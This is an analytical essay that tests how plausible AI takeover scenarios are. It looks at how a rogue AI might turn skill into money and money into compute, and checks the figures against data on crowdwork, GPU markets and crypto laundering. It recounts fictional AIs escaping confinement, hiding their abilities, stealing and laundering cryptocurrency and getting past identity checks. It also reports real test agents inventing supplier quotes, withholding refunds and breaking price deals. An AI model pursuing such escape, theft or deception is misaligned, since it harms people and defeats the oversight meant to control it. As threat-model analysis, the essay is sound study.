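# The assumption of frictionless resource growth in AI takeover scenarios

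## What the resource snowball is and what could slow it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems take control of the world from people against their wishes. Philosophers, AI researchers and fiction writers have published detailed accounts of how this could happen, and many of them describe the same sequence. An AI that is good at something uses that skill to get money. It spends the money on computing power, or compute, which mostly means time on GPUs, the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. With more compute, it can run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train a better successor, so its skill grows. It then repeats the cycle with more skill, money and compute.

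A resource snowball is a loop in which an AI uses gains in money, compute or capability to produce larger gains. Each link in the loop, such as turning skill into money or money into compute, is a conversion step.

Writers need a snowball when their AI starts with little. Suppose a rogue AI, meaning one that runs outside the control of its developer and any other human operator, has copied itself onto a single rented server. It may be very clever, but the people who would like to switch it off have nearly all the world's hardware, money and weapons. With a snowball, the AI can get from the server to a position of strength without any single enormous windfall. An AI that starts with plenty of resources needs the snowball much less. For example, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that whoever trains the first AI of roughly human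 ability already has enough compute to run several hundred million copies of it. The copies could then quickly come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known early version of the loop in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 6, he asks how a superintelligent agent that began as mere software could take over the world.

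He starts with six tasks, and says that an AI has a "superpower" if it excels at one of them by a wide enough margin. Intelligence amplification is improving AI systems, including itself. Strategizing is long-range planning against intelligent opponents. Social manipulation is persuasion, hacking is finding and using security flaws, and technology research is designing things like weapons and surveillance systems. Economic productivity is the mix of skills that lets an AI do valuable intellectual work. The snowball draws mainly on three of these. Economic productivity brings in wealth that can pay for hardware, hacking lets the AI steal money or seize computers directly, and intelligence amplification makes the AI on those computers smarter.

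Bostrom then imagines a takeover in four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, though human programmers still do most of the work. Recursive self-improvement begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so its ability rises sharply and it acquires whichever superpowers it lacked. During covert preparation, it makes a plan, hides what it can do, escapes any confinement and gathers resources. Overt implementation starts once the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy, and may begin with a strike that wipes out humanity. The AI seeks what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

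Bostrom mentions money only briefly, in his account of the covert phase. He writes that the AI might engage in legal or illegal economic activity and spend the proceeds on computing power, data and other resources. It might also gain hardware by spreading over the internet. He does not say how much an AI could earn in a week, what share it would lose before it could spend the money, or how many computers it could buy before sellers ran out or began to ask questions.

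The gap weakens Bostrom's scenario less than one might expect, because his AI is already "strongly superintelligent" by the time it needs money, and extra hardware only widens its lead. He thinks a single pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get it through covert preparation. Acquiring resources matters far more in scenarios where a weaker AI gets loose and relies on the snowball to become superintelligent.

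His definition of a superpower also obscures some of the difficulty. An agent has the economic productivity superpower only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. An AI on a handful of servers can hardly meet that standard, however good its work, because its output depends on how many copies are running. The superpower therefore seems to be a late result of the resource snowball rather than its starting point.

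Bostrom discusses the purchase of hardware two chapters earlier, where he models how fast an AI's intelligence might rise. His equation sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort put into improving the system (its "optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. He expects recalcitrance to be fairly low for hardware because, in the short term, twice the funding buys twice the computers. A system that began on a PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, though a program that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. Somewhat later, demand for machines to run digital minds may push up the price, and new factories normally take several years to add supply.

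He also thinks there may be a "hardware overhang", meaning enough existing computers to run vast numbers of copies of the software as soon as it exists. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion of an online reading group on the book doubted that this could do much, because people had probably exhausted such reserves already and the reserves could give only a one-time boost anyway.

Other members of the group noticed practical limits in the *Superintelligence 8* thread, which covers chapter 6. One said that a trading AI might make billions of dollars but would then have to buy companies and run them. Another expected the world to shut its stock markets rather than tolerate one dominant trader, and a third noted that trial and error and outside delays take time. The thread's opening post quotes a more basic complaint from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom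 had simply assumed that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if an elephant and a mouse were the better comparison.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) raises a related doubt about the first conversion step. One of the things Bostrom means by intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, but that skill alone does not give an AI the ability to do science, use language well or manipulate people. He needs a much broader definition to get all six superpowers, and the critique argues that he switches between the two definitions. This objection is much weaker for an AI that already does paid work in many fields, because nobody has to infer its skills from a definition. How much that work would earn, and how fast, remains an open question.

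### Friction and exposure

Friction is anything that makes a conversion step yield less, take longer, stop growing or fail. Each of those effects has its own name.

Loss is the share of value that disappears in a conversion step. For example, a traveler who changes dollars into euros at an airport and then straight back ends up with fewer dollars.

Delay is the time between putting a resource into a step and having the result ready to reinvest. A baker whose restaurant customers pay after thirty days cannot use that money to buy flour until then, even if the bread has a high profit margin.

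A ceiling is the point beyond which a market cannot absorb more, or a supply cannot provide more, at any useful speed. The only barber in a village of 400 people can work longer hours or buy a second chair, but the village still has only 400 potential customers.

A chokepoint is a step that depends on a few suppliers, institutions or officials who can refuse. For example, even a skilled carpenter needs a permit to build a house. For an AI with money to spend, the obvious chokepoint is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which banks, exchanges and some cloud providers verify a client's identity before serving them.

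Exposure is the growing chance that others will notice and oppose an operation as it expands. A student who sells a few sandwiches from a dormitory room may carry on for months, but if the student sells 300 a day, somebody will call the health inspector.

### The arithmetic

Suppose one pass round the loop multiplies resources by *g*, loses a share *L* along the way, and takes time *T*. Each dollar that goes in comes out as *g*(1 − *L*) dollars, so the snowball grows only if

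*g*(1 − *L*) > 1.

After *n* passes the starting sum has grown by that factor *n* times over. Setting the result equal to a target, and solving for *n*, gives the number of passes. Multiplying by *T* gives the time:

time = *T* × ln(target / start) / ln(*g*(1 − *L*)).

In *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), a Nautilus story by the physicist Max Tegmark, fictional researchers called the Omega Team rent cloud computers on which their AI's software does small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two, and customers typically pay after about eight hours, so the team doubles its money every eight hours until it starts to run out of jobs. After that, it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

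An AI that has $1 million and needs $1 billion must increase its money a thousandfold. With *g* = 2 and no loss, the formula gives 9.97 passes. At eight hours per pass, ten whole passes take 80 hours.

If 30% is lost in each pass, the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.4, the number of passes rises to 21, and the job takes 168 hours, or one week. If each pass also takes a week instead of eight hours, perhaps because customers pay late or a bank holds the transfers, the job takes 21 weeks.

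The final case has no loss or delay, only Tegmark's limit of $1 million of income a day. The AI reaches that limit on the first day, since its first eight-hour pass alone would earn $1 million. From then on it earns $1 million a day, so the remaining $999 million takes 999 days, or about two years and nine months.

In this example, a ceiling delays the AI far more than a loss does. The 30% loss adds less than four days to the original 80 hours, while the ceiling adds more than 990 days. This is because loss and delay slow growth but leave it exponential, whereas a ceiling makes it linear. If the target doubles to $2 billion, the AI with no friction needs one more pass of eight hours, while the AI under the ceiling needs another 1,000 days. Even if the AI under the ceiling started with $100 million, it would need 900 days to reach the original target of $1 billion.

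The snowball can absorb some loss because its resources would otherwise double with each pass, but with *g* = 2 it stops growing at a loss of 50%. A few moderate losses can add up to nearly that much, because they compound from one conversion step to the next. An AI that loses 10% when it sells its work, 20% when it moves the money and 30% when it buys compute keeps 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Its resources then grow by 0.8% per pass, and the thousandfold increase takes 867 passes, or 289 days. In an ordinary business with *g* = 1.2, a loss of 17% is enough to make the snowball shrink.

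*g* can also fall over time. In his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom describes a competitive market in which investors bid up the price of computing until one more copy of a digital mind costs about as much to run as it earns. Competition alone then brings *g* for the next dollar down to about 1, which stops the snowball. He makes an exception for a project that is the only one to have mastered the technology, because it might have enough bargaining power to pay less for its machines.

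A ceiling limits growth only within its own market. An AI that could work in a hundred separate markets, each with a ceiling of $1 million a day, would need about ten days to make its billion. The figure of 1,000 days therefore depends on the assumption that the AI can't enter other markets, but Tegmark's team does expand into another one, entertainment.

The formula has no term for chokepoints or exposure, because these mostly affect whether the AI finishes at all. Suppose each pass carries a 5% risk that somebody shuts the operation down. The AI then has a 60% chance of surviving ten passes and a 34% chance of surviving 21. A loss therefore does more harm than just adding four days, since it forces the AI to make more passes and run the risk each time. A constant 5% probably also understates the risk, as exposure rises with the size of the operation.

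### What each scenario starts with

Authors either leave a friction out or name it and have their AI overcome it. The same author often does both, so it is more useful to sort the individual frictions than the stories. Bostrom's covert phase includes no loss, delay or ceiling as the AI turns income into hardware. Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) does both. Its AI, Clippy, dumps a large amount of cryptocurrency on the market and launders the proceeds, and Branwen gives no figure for what the selling and laundering cost. Branwen does name the next obstacles, which are identity checks and cloud companies' default account limits, but Clippy gets past them within a day. Similarly, in the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's vignette *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), the largest data centers are heavily secured, but the AI gets hold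 of machines anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give friction a larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, spends its first night thinking on 200,000 GPUs, but after it escapes it can find only 2,000. The shortage hurts Sable because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version dropped this assumption, partly to stay closer to current AI systems. On 2,000 GPUs, Sable cannot work out how to make itself smarter without changing what it wants, and the breakthrough comes three years after Sable emerged, according to SuperSummary's study guide.

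Yudkowsky and Soares included these obstacles more as a concession to the reader than as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that they wanted an especially slow scenario among the plausible ones, and that it is entirely plausible Sable could have skipped the whole phase.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by Joshua Clymer, are two other scenarios from 2025. In both, the AI stays inside the company that built it, where compute is plentiful from the start.

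| Author | Year | What the AI starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Superintelligence, before it goes looking for money |
| Tegmark | 2017 | A company's own computer cluster, with people to do the buying and selling |
| Branwen | 2022 | One hacked cloud server |
| Karnofsky | 2022 | The compute that trained it, enough for several hundred million copies |
| Steinhardt | 2023 | One user's session, left running for several weeks |
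| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | The data centers of a fictional leading AI company |
| Clymer | 2025 | The data centers of the fictional company that trained it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | 200,000 GPUs for one night, then 2,000 after its escape |

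## Turning skill into money by selling work and products

The simplest way for an AI to get money is to sell work or products. Tegmark's Omega Team story, the prologue to his book *Life 3.0* (2017), describes this in more detail than the other scenarios and gives enough figures for a reader to check it.

### From piecework to a media empire

The Omega Team is a secretive group inside a technology company. Its AI, Prometheus, runs on the company's own cluster with no internet connection, and at first it excels only at programming other AI systems. In the Nautilus extract, the team launches Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. It redesigns itself repeatedly, and by nightfall the team decides it is ready to earn money.

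The team begins with Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people small sums for short jobs such as transcribing a recording or labeling an image. Prometheus can do about half of the types of job offered there. It writes a small program for each type, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon computers, using thousands of worker accounts the team had opened in the names of fictitious people. The team's money doubles every eight hours until income levels off at about $1 million a day.

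The Omegas consider the stock market next, but new rules on derivatives, introduced after the previous year's crash, limit what they could make there. Computer games look better. They think that Prometheus could use $1 million of cloud computing to make, within a day, a game at least as addictive as *Skyrim*, which grossed over $400 million in its first week. If their game brought in $250 million in a week, the original million would have doubled eight times in eight days. They expect to have $10 billion before long by releasing more games every day.

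A security specialist on the team talks them out of it. Games need full access to the player's computer, so the team could not confine the code, and Prometheus might use it to escape. The team rules out most other software for the same reason.

They settle on animated films and series, which customers can watch without running any software Prometheus wrote. The first film, finished on Sunday, costs most of the $1 million earned that day on Mechanical Turk. The website opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free, and the others cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months, by which time the company is beginning to rival Disney.

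By then the Omegas need to hide what they are doing as well as find customers. Shell companies pose as independent film producers in remote towns, and spokespeople in a Manhattan office repeat the cover story when outsiders start to speculate about strong AI. Because heavy use of rented computers would also arouse suspicion, the team hires engineers to build large data centers around the world, owned through companies with no visible connection to one another. It also hires scientists and engineers at several sites and gives them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years they are making better computer hardware than anyone else. Other firms secretly controlled by the team sell new batteries, solar panels and medicines, and an alliance of these companies eventually takes over most of the work of governments.

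People run every stage of this scheme. Prometheus can only send messages and documents to a single computer that the team controls. The Omegas open the accounts, rent the servers, buy the advertising and hire the staff, and they refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could operate directly. They get past most chokepoints easily because they are real people with an employer and skilled lawyers. A rogue AI would have to recruit accomplices or impersonate a person at each one. The story is therefore a better guide to what a superhuman AI could earn for its owners than to what it could earn alone.

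### Checking the arithmetic

Tegmark's opening figures agree with each other. Money that doubles every eight hours grows by about 9% an hour and eightfold in a day. Six doublings between Friday evening and Sunday evening would turn each dollar into $64, with $56 of that coming in the last 24 hours. He does not say how much the team starts with, but about $18,000 on Friday would be enough to make a profit of $1 million on Sunday.

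Nothing can grow at that rate for long. After 16 days, a single dollar would exceed the world's annual output. The income of Tegmark's Omegas slows down much sooner. It grows from $1 million a day on the first weekend to $10 million a day about a month later, doubling roughly every 9 days. It then takes another two months to reach $100 million a day, doubling about every 18 days.

The eight-hour figure describes invested money, while the later two describe daily revenue. One way to compare them is by how long the team takes to collect a given sum. If revenue rises smoothly between Tegmark's figures, it adds up to about $2.5 billion over the three months. At the original rate, $1 million would have become $2.5 billion in less than four days. The Omegas still get very rich, but it takes them more than 20 times as long as their first weekend would suggest.

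Tegmark names several frictions, including the eight-hour wait for payment, the limited supply of tasks and the need to avoid attention. The Omegas also sell no games or other software, because they fear that Prometheus will escape. This last friction exists only because they want to stay in control, and an AI working for itself would have no reason to give up those sales.

Tegmark passes over other frictions, such as identity checks on the thousands of false accounts or Amazon holding back payments. No competitor has a similar AI. Advertising and word of mouth bring in viewers as fast as the company needs them. At 49 cents an episode, making $10 million a day means selling more than 20 million episodes a day on a website that did not exist a month or so earlier, and $100 million a day means selling about 200 million. He doesn't mention permits or a wait for a grid connection for the data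 centers, though he does make them largely solar-powered. The rejected games plan is even more optimistic. At $250 million each, it would take 40 hits to make $10 billion, all competing for the same players' money and free time. A review of the book in New Left Review complains more broadly that Tegmark has no time for the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence.

### The size of Mechanical Turk

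Tegmark's ceiling of $1 million a day is the easiest of his figures to compare with real data, because researchers studied Mechanical Turk closely during the years he was writing.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated the number of workers with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many fish. The researchers applied this method to a short survey that they posted every 15 minutes for 28 months and that 39,461 people answered. A simple version of the calculation gave about 12,000 workers, but this was too low because a few very active people appeared in the samples repeatedly while many others hardly ever did. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated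 that there were about 178,800 workers, of whom only about 2,450 were available at any given moment. If 2,450 people are working at every moment of the day, together they work 58,800 hours a day.

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plugin to log 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour and the mean was $3.13, counting time spent on tasks that workers abandoned or weren't paid for. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work.

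The figure of 2,450 may reflect the size of the survey more than the number of people at work. Difallah and colleagues derived it from the chance that a worker would answer the survey in a given month, and the survey only had room for about 2,900 answers a month. A second estimate avoids this problem by multiplying average earnings by the number of workers. The workers whom Hara and colleagues logged earned an average of $95.96 each over about 70 days, or $1.38 a day. That can be multiplied by the full 178,800 workers, which is too many because they were not all active at once, or by the monthly average of 27,824 active workers in CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures*, which covers 2016 to 2020.

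| Assumption | Total pay per day |
|---|---|
| 2,450 people at work around the clock, at $2 an hour | $118,000 |
| The same people at $3.13 an hour | $184,000 |
| The same people at $11.58 an hour | $681,000 |
| 178,800 workers earning $1.38 a day | $247,000 |
| 27,824 workers earning $1.38 a day | $38,000 |

All five totals are below $1 million, and the highest is based on a pay rate that very few workers received. The totals also cover every task on the site, but Prometheus could do only about half of the categories. Tegmark's ceiling is probably too high by a factor of at least five. There may also have been too few customers. Pew Research Center counted 294 requesters over five days in December 2015, and each would have had to spend an average of $3,400 a day for Prometheus to earn $1 million a day.

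A lower ceiling on earnings would do the Omegas little harm. At $184,000 a day, they would need five or six days to pay for their first film instead of one, and the piecework mainly saves them from asking their company's chief financial officer for cash. The lower ceiling would matter much more to a rogue AI with no employer to fall back on.

### What AI agents have earned so far

AI agents have tried to run real but very small businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which had lost money partly because staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss.

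The second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Revenue stayed small. In one message, the AI serving as Claudius's chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

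Claudius also needed a lot of help from people, who stocked the shelves and had to be consulted before it made purchases. Staff had to stop it from signing an illegal contract for onions and from offering a security guard less than the minimum wage. According to Futurism, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a similar shop with $1,000 to spend, and the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

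KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a larger, later experiment by Andon Labs, which gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) notes that the two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, so their legal employer is still a human company rather than the AI.

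Simulations allow a cleaner comparison between models. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an AI starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with unreliable suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored just over $8,000. At that rate, its money doubled about every three months, compared with every eight hours for the Omegas. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Even then, the money would double only every 52 days, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers.

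In a competitive version, several models run rival machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record there in August 2026 with an average of $11,182. It invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and ignored customers who were owed money. Over six runs it paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have reduced its profit only slightly. A real business that treated people this way would soon face complaints, but in the simulation every report to management got the same automatic reply.

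The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to what an AI could sell over the internet. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. An AI attempts each project, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the figure as 16.1%.

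Nobody paid for this work, but the figures allow a rough estimate of *g*, the return on each dollar spent. The average project is worth about $580. If Fable 5 attempted all of them and clients paid only for the 15.8% that were good enough, it would earn about $92 per attempt. The researchers let it spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, it would get back about 61 cents for each dollar. It would make a profit only if its average cost per project stayed below $92.

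An AI that attempted only the projects it could do well would have a *g* of nearly 4, even at $150 each. But it would have trouble knowing which ones those are. The Center for AI Safety found that AI workers tend to overrate their own output. Its automated judge also passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. An AI freelancer that made the same mistake would send clients a lot of bad work and damage its reputation.

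Newer models have not closed the gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) tested models on tasks that their colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then evaluated their successors and found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

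The evidence is mixed on how well a much stronger system would do. Gullibility and bad scheduling are failures of skill, and skill is improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in nine months. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on terms and get paid, and a rogue AI would meet the most friction in these steps.

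The tests provide almost no evidence of how much a superhuman AI could earn, because they all limit earnings to low amounts. A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would be worth about $140,000, and greater intelligence would not increase the number of people who walk past a simulated vending machine. Opus 5's $11,182 is therefore not a sound forecast of what Prometheus could earn.

### New markets and rival sellers

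A defender of Tegmark's story can reply that a superhuman earner would leave a market that limited its earnings. The Omegas leave Mechanical Turk after a weekend, and within a few years they sell things that nobody else can make. Human businesses grow in the same way, and an AI that could learn a new trade in a day would grow faster. Freelance data also suggest that AI can increase demand for some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

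However, each new market brings its own delays. Prometheus needs a weekend to learn filmmaking, and its company needs three months to find enough viewers. The Omegas' cancer drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take time no matter how clever its inventor is.

Competition is a more serious problem. The Omegas double their money because requesters pay $2, a price set by human labor, for work that costs the Omegas less than $1. A second team with a similar AI could offer the same work for $1.60 and still make a good profit. At $1.40, the Omegas' money would take about 16 hours to double instead of eight, and at $1 it would stop growing. New markets would not help for long, because the rival could enter those too.

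Tegmark avoids this by giving the Omegas no rivals. In Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that no other team in the story comes close to matching them, whereas teams in the history of technology have usually had only modest leads. Tegmark argues that a fast enough takeoff would leave nobody time to catch up. Hanson grants that a team that found a way to grow that fast could stay ahead, but says this gives no reason to expect that any team will find one.

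Sellers could protect their margins by agreeing not to undercut each other, but the vending simulations suggest AI sellers may not keep such agreements. When three models ran competing machines on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs.

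Competition matters less the further ahead the AI is. An AI with abilities that nobody else sells could charge high prices until others caught up. A few months might be enough, since the Omegas collect their $2.5 billion in three. An AI no better than the best models on sale would have much less to offer. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the cost of hiring that model as a software engineer at under $6 an hour, so a rogue AI selling the same skill could not charge much more. A rogue copy of a commercial model would be in an especially weak position, because its developer would be openly selling the same work to customers who could check whom they were paying.

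## Stolen money and rented computing power

An AI that steals money does not have to find customers, wait for them to pay or match a rival's prices. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Branwen's Clippy, which has already robbed a cryptocurrency, considers earning money as an outsourcing company or a stock trader, but rejects both because they would take too long. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, probably turns to crime as well after it escapes. Clippy rents more GPUs than any company in the world uses, whereas Sable makes do with 1% of the hardware it had at its developer.

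### Clippy's week

Clippy starts as an experimental model that a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, leaves training overnight. It gets out through a badly written website and copies itself onto somebody else's cloud server, where it runs as slowly as it would on a laptop. It then starts breaking into other machines.

Clippy now has to decide how fast to move. If nobody has noticed its escape, it would do best to hide for years or even decades. If somebody has, waiting could be fatal, because there is only one copy of it. Nobody at MoogleBook has noticed, but Clippy cannot be sure, so it hurries. Branwen calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make. The hurry also leaves the plot little room for friction, since an AI that fears discovery within hours cannot wait for a bank to release a payment or for a new data center to open.

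On Friday, Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency whose coins are worth a few billion dollars in total. It uses the flaw to create extra coins that look genuine, increasing the supply by more than 20%, and sells them. On Saturday the currency's developers work out what happened, but Clippy has already moved the proceeds through other currencies and exchanges and is renting every GPU it can find. By Sunday it is spending its several hundred million dollars at a rate of $50 million an hour.

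At that rate, $300 million lasts six hours and $500 million lasts ten. Branwen accounts for this by having Clippy's money start to run out the same day. Clippy then steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency by tricking employees of a game company, who will not notice for a week.

In those few hours, Clippy uses the rented GPUs to search for a software flaw, and finds one in Linux that lets it take over about a billion internet-connected devices. After that it hardly needs to rent anything. In the story, the money therefore has to keep buying computing power for less than a day, while Clippy goes from controlling a small number of hacked machines to a very large number.

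### Cashing out

Clippy first has to turn its new coins into money it can spend. A currency's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but a seller can collect only what buyers are offering that day.

Some of Clippy's sales go through liquidity pools, which hold two currencies and let anyone swap one for the other. In a common design, a program sets the price so that the product of the two balances stays constant. Suppose a pool holds $10 million in dollars and coins worth another $10 million. Someone who sells it $10 million of coins gets only $5 million, because doubling the coins halves the dollars. Selling $90 million of coins brings in $9 million, and no sale can bring in more than the $10 million the pool holds.

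Branwen's figures allow for such a loss. If the currency is worth $3 billion, 20% of it is worth $600 million at the old price. An AI that ends up with $300 million has lost half of that but still has "several hundred million". The price eventually falls to zero, and the MoogleBook researcher, who owned some of the coins, loses his money.

It is less clear that enough buyers would turn up. To give Clippy $300 million, they would have to spend a tenth of the currency's market value in about a day, on a new coin that somebody was visibly selling in bulk. Paper wealth is much easier to get than cash. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes an AI agent called Terminal of Truths that promoted a joke currency until its own holding was worth over $1 million. If the agent had sold everything at once, it would probably have received much less.

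Somebody could also freeze the money. Marino and Juels explain that a bank can block a payment or an account, but that nobody can normally halt or reverse a transfer on a blockchain, the shared public record that a cryptocurrency runs on. Authorities can step in where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, mainly at exchanges, but also at a cloud company that accepted Clippy's coins. These controls have gaps, because some exchanges check their customers poorly or operate in countries with little regulation.

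In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea. Eleven days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that the thieves had converted 83% of the money into bitcoin. In April he said that exchanges and other firms had frozen just under 4%, and that investigators had lost track of about 28% but could still trace the rest.

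Branwen therefore seems right to treat freezing as a minor loss, but the speed is harder to accept. Clippy converts $500 million in one day and brings down human society by the following Thursday. The Bybit thieves converted roughly $100 million a day into bitcoin, which they still had to exchange for something ordinary sellers would accept. At their pace, $500 million would take about five days.

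### What $50 million an hour would buy

The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Clippy's $50 million an hour pays for 25 million of them at $2, or 17.7 million at $2.82, the average in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

Branwen's own multiples imply a somewhat lower number. Clippy's compute rises more than 100-fold when it starts renting and more than 10,000-fold when it has a billion hijacked devices. If both multiples use the same base, the rented hardware matches about 10 million of those devices.

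The world did not have 25 million H100s to rent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, and that about 16 million were running. If installation took six months instead of three, the number running falls to 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that these "H100-equivalents" count other chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. The sales estimates for individual chips could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, but even an error that large would not give Clippy enough machines at $2 each.

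Comparing dollar amounts avoids the problem of counting chips. The table converts several annual figures from Epoch AI into dollars per hour and adds the cost of Sable's hardware at $2 per GPU.

| Purchase | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Sable's 2,000 GPUs | $4,000 |
| Anthropic's lease of one xAI data center and part of another (up to $15 billion a year) | $1.7 million |
| All of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 ($50 billion) | $5.7 million |
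| Every AI chip running at the end of 2025, at $2.82 per H100-equivalent | $45 million |
| Clippy's rentals | $50 million |

Clippy spends nearly nine times as much per hour as OpenAI. A buyer would need 29 deals the size of Anthropic's lease to match what Clippy buys in one weekend.

Branwen sets the story in "20XX", so the comparison with 2025 may be unfair. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. That would put about 48 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of 2026, and Clippy's 25 million would be about half of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which Kokotajlo's team published with its scenario in 2025, projects a stock of 100 million by the end of 2027, of which Clippy would need a quarter.

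A later date helps less than it seems from these numbers, because chips also get cheaper, so Clippy's $50 million an hour would rent more of them. Its share of the world's AI compute depends on what all that compute would rent for. At $2.82 an hour each, 48 million H100s are worth $135 million an hour, and Clippy takes 37% of that. For its share to fall to 1%, the world's AI compute would have to rent for $5 billion an hour, or about $44 trillion a year, which is more than the US economy produces now. A share of 10% would still require a market of $4.4 trillion a year.

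Branwen's figure is probably too high. AI could conceivably enlarge the economy enough to make it possible, but Clippy is supposed to be among the first AIs able to do anything like this. The people around it still go to the office and argue with reviewers, which suggests that AI has not yet transformed the economy.

### Finding the machines

Even a much smaller order would be hard to fill, because most of the world's GPUs are already in use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that GPUs of every type available for hourly rental had sold out in early 2026. The firm, which helps AI companies find hardware, looked for just 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

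SemiAnalysis notes that suppliers of hourly rentals seldom change their prices, even as the share of machines in use goes up and down. A buyer in a hurry therefore cannot count on outbidding others and may find no machines left to rent. In the terms used for the snowball, this shortage is a ceiling rather than a loss.

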